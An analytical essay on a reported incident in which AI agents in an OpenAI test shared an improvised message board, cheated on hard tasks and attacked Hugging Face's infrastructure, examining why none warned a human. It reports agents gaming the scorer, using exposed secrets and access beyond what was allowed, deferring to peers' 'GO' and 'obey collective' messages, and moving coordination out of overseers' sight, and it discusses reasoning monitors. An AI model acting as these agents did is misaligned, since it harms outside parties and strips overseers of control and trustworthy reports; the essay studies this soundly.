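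In a smaller sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that they or their peers were doing something unintended, and found none that concluded the attack was part of its task. The website's figure of 20 therefore probably greatly understates how many agents were aware of a problem, but fewer than one agent in 200 considered telling a human.

None of those agents pursued the idea. One noticed exposed login details and decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised a major security breach and wondered whether to notify someone, but wrote "No user" and decided only to avoid using the secrets it had found. Others raised their concerns on the message board, where one called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in the logs.

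A few agents refused to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised malicious activity and decided to avoid it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes two refusals by agents that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but doesn't report how many agents refused. Another agent avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using the access it had gained.

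An agent that doesn't join, or leaves without saying why, contributes nothing further, but it isn't dissenting, because nobody learns from it that anything is wrong. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but they can't all be counted as refusing, since many may not have been running at the time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined. At most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

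Some agents did openly voice objections to their peers. OpenAI quotes a post in which an agent declined to take part, and reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This account partly contradicts the Cooperative AI Foundation's statement, published the same day, that there was no evidence of agents trying to report or stop the others. There is still no evidence that any agent reported the others to a human.

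In one case a single objection stopped a plan. An agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first dropped the idea. The objector had the same name as the agent whose discoveries made the attack possible, so an agent could apparently reject one tactic while playing a central part in the rest of the attack. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal and went ahead when none replied.

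### Did the group silence objections?

Some agents treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Other agents wanted a second agent to risk failing its own task to benefit the rest, and it wrote: "We should obey collective."

The clearest example of an agent dropping its objection comes from OpenAI. An agent paused because it thought it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, treating the message as authorisation. This looks like the conformity that researchers have produced with scripted peers, but the agent might have resumed without the message. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, many agents changed their answers without hearing from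 peers.

It is also hard to tell why agents joined so quickly. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them showed that part of the attack worked. They may have been following the crowd, or each may have judged that a proven method was worth using. Deutsch and Gerard would call the second explanation informational influence, which requires no pressure to conform.

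Wijk and colleagues had their AI analysts label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
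| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents apparently expected the attack to help with the test. However, the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and Weng and colleagues found that models don't reliably report social influence.

At most six agents in the transcripts thought of warning a human, and the reasons quoted for not doing so mostly concern the task or the lack of a channel. If peer pressure had been the main reason for the lack of warnings, the transcripts should contain many agents that thought of warning a human and dropped the idea because of the others. The group may have affected agents earlier and less directly, by giving them somewhere other than OpenAI to take their doubts. Some agents treated the board as a reasonable authority.

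### Agents that were already looking for a way to cheat

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Its peers' example could then have helped the agent justify what it was doing anyway. The Foundation suggests this may also explain why it found no evidence of reports.

OpenAI's technical report supports the first part of this argument. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. The 1,200 agents were therefore not a representative sample of the tens of thousands in the test. Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible and had started looking for another way to get a passing score.

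An agent that reported the others might also have exposed its own cheating. That risk probably didn't hold the agents back, though, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seldom reasoned about hiding anything from humans. They were much more concerned with fooling the automatic scorer.

A willingness to cheat on a test doesn't fully explain an attack on an outside company. The agent that paused until it read "GO" was reluctant at first, and OpenAI lists messages from peers among the causes of the incident. Both explanations could be true. Agents could have come to the board while looking for a way to cheat, and the other agents could then have led them further than they would have gone alone.

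Training may have made the agents more likely to follow one another. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which communicate through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour arose because the models generalised from their multi-agent training, where collaboration is useful. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent was important in making them defer to other agents. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration was a possible explanation, but investigating it was outside their remit.

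If that is right, the agents already had a habit of deferring to others and didn't need much pressure from this group. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Such training might have stopped the agent that obeyed "GO". It might also have led the other agent to ignore the veto on its email, because the veto came from a peer with no more authority.

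### No obvious way to report

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' instructions specified which weakness each agent could use and stated that other approaches would fail. No user was following the conversation. A warning to OpenAI would have been an internal report, which developers' rules generally favour, but an agent would have had to find its own way to deliver it.

These agents were unusually good at finding ways to communicate. They had improvised the board, and one had considered emailing a stranger to ask for data. But Wijk and colleagues found that even agents that remarked on the lack of a reporting channel never looked for one, so the missing channel can't fully explain why they didn't report. Agents put enormous effort into overcoming obstacles to a passing score, and reporting wouldn't have helped them pass.

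Different instructions might have changed what the agents did. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked infrastructure during the same test. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's published figures don't cover reporting, but in staged whistleblowing tests, reporting also depended heavily on the agent's instructions.

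A warning would also have needed someone to act on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Because the monitor is separate from the agents, it can raise an alarm even if no agent reports its peers.

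### The missing comparison

If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 percent chance of warning humans, the chance of at least one warning would have been 99.9 percent. But the agents weren't independent, because about 95 percent of those involved were copies of one internal research model and they were reading the same board. The incident is therefore good evidence about how that model behaved in this setting, where it did not warn humans unprompted, but much weaker evidence about other models.

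This case can't show that a majority suppressed warnings. The agents didn't vote on whether to tell anyone, and no comparison group of agents found the same evidence while working alone. The evidence that group influence led some agents to continue is stronger than the evidence that it kept them from warning a human. It seems at least as plausible that they warned no one because they were focused on passing the test or because nothing prompted them to report.

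An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same evidence of an attack to agents working alone, to agents whose peers support the attack, and to agents with one peer that objects. If only the lone agents warned a human, the group would be the likely cause of the others' silence. If none of the agents did, even with a clear reporting channel, the problem would lie more with the model. Outside researchers can't run this test on the main model from the incident, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access, even for its own researchers.
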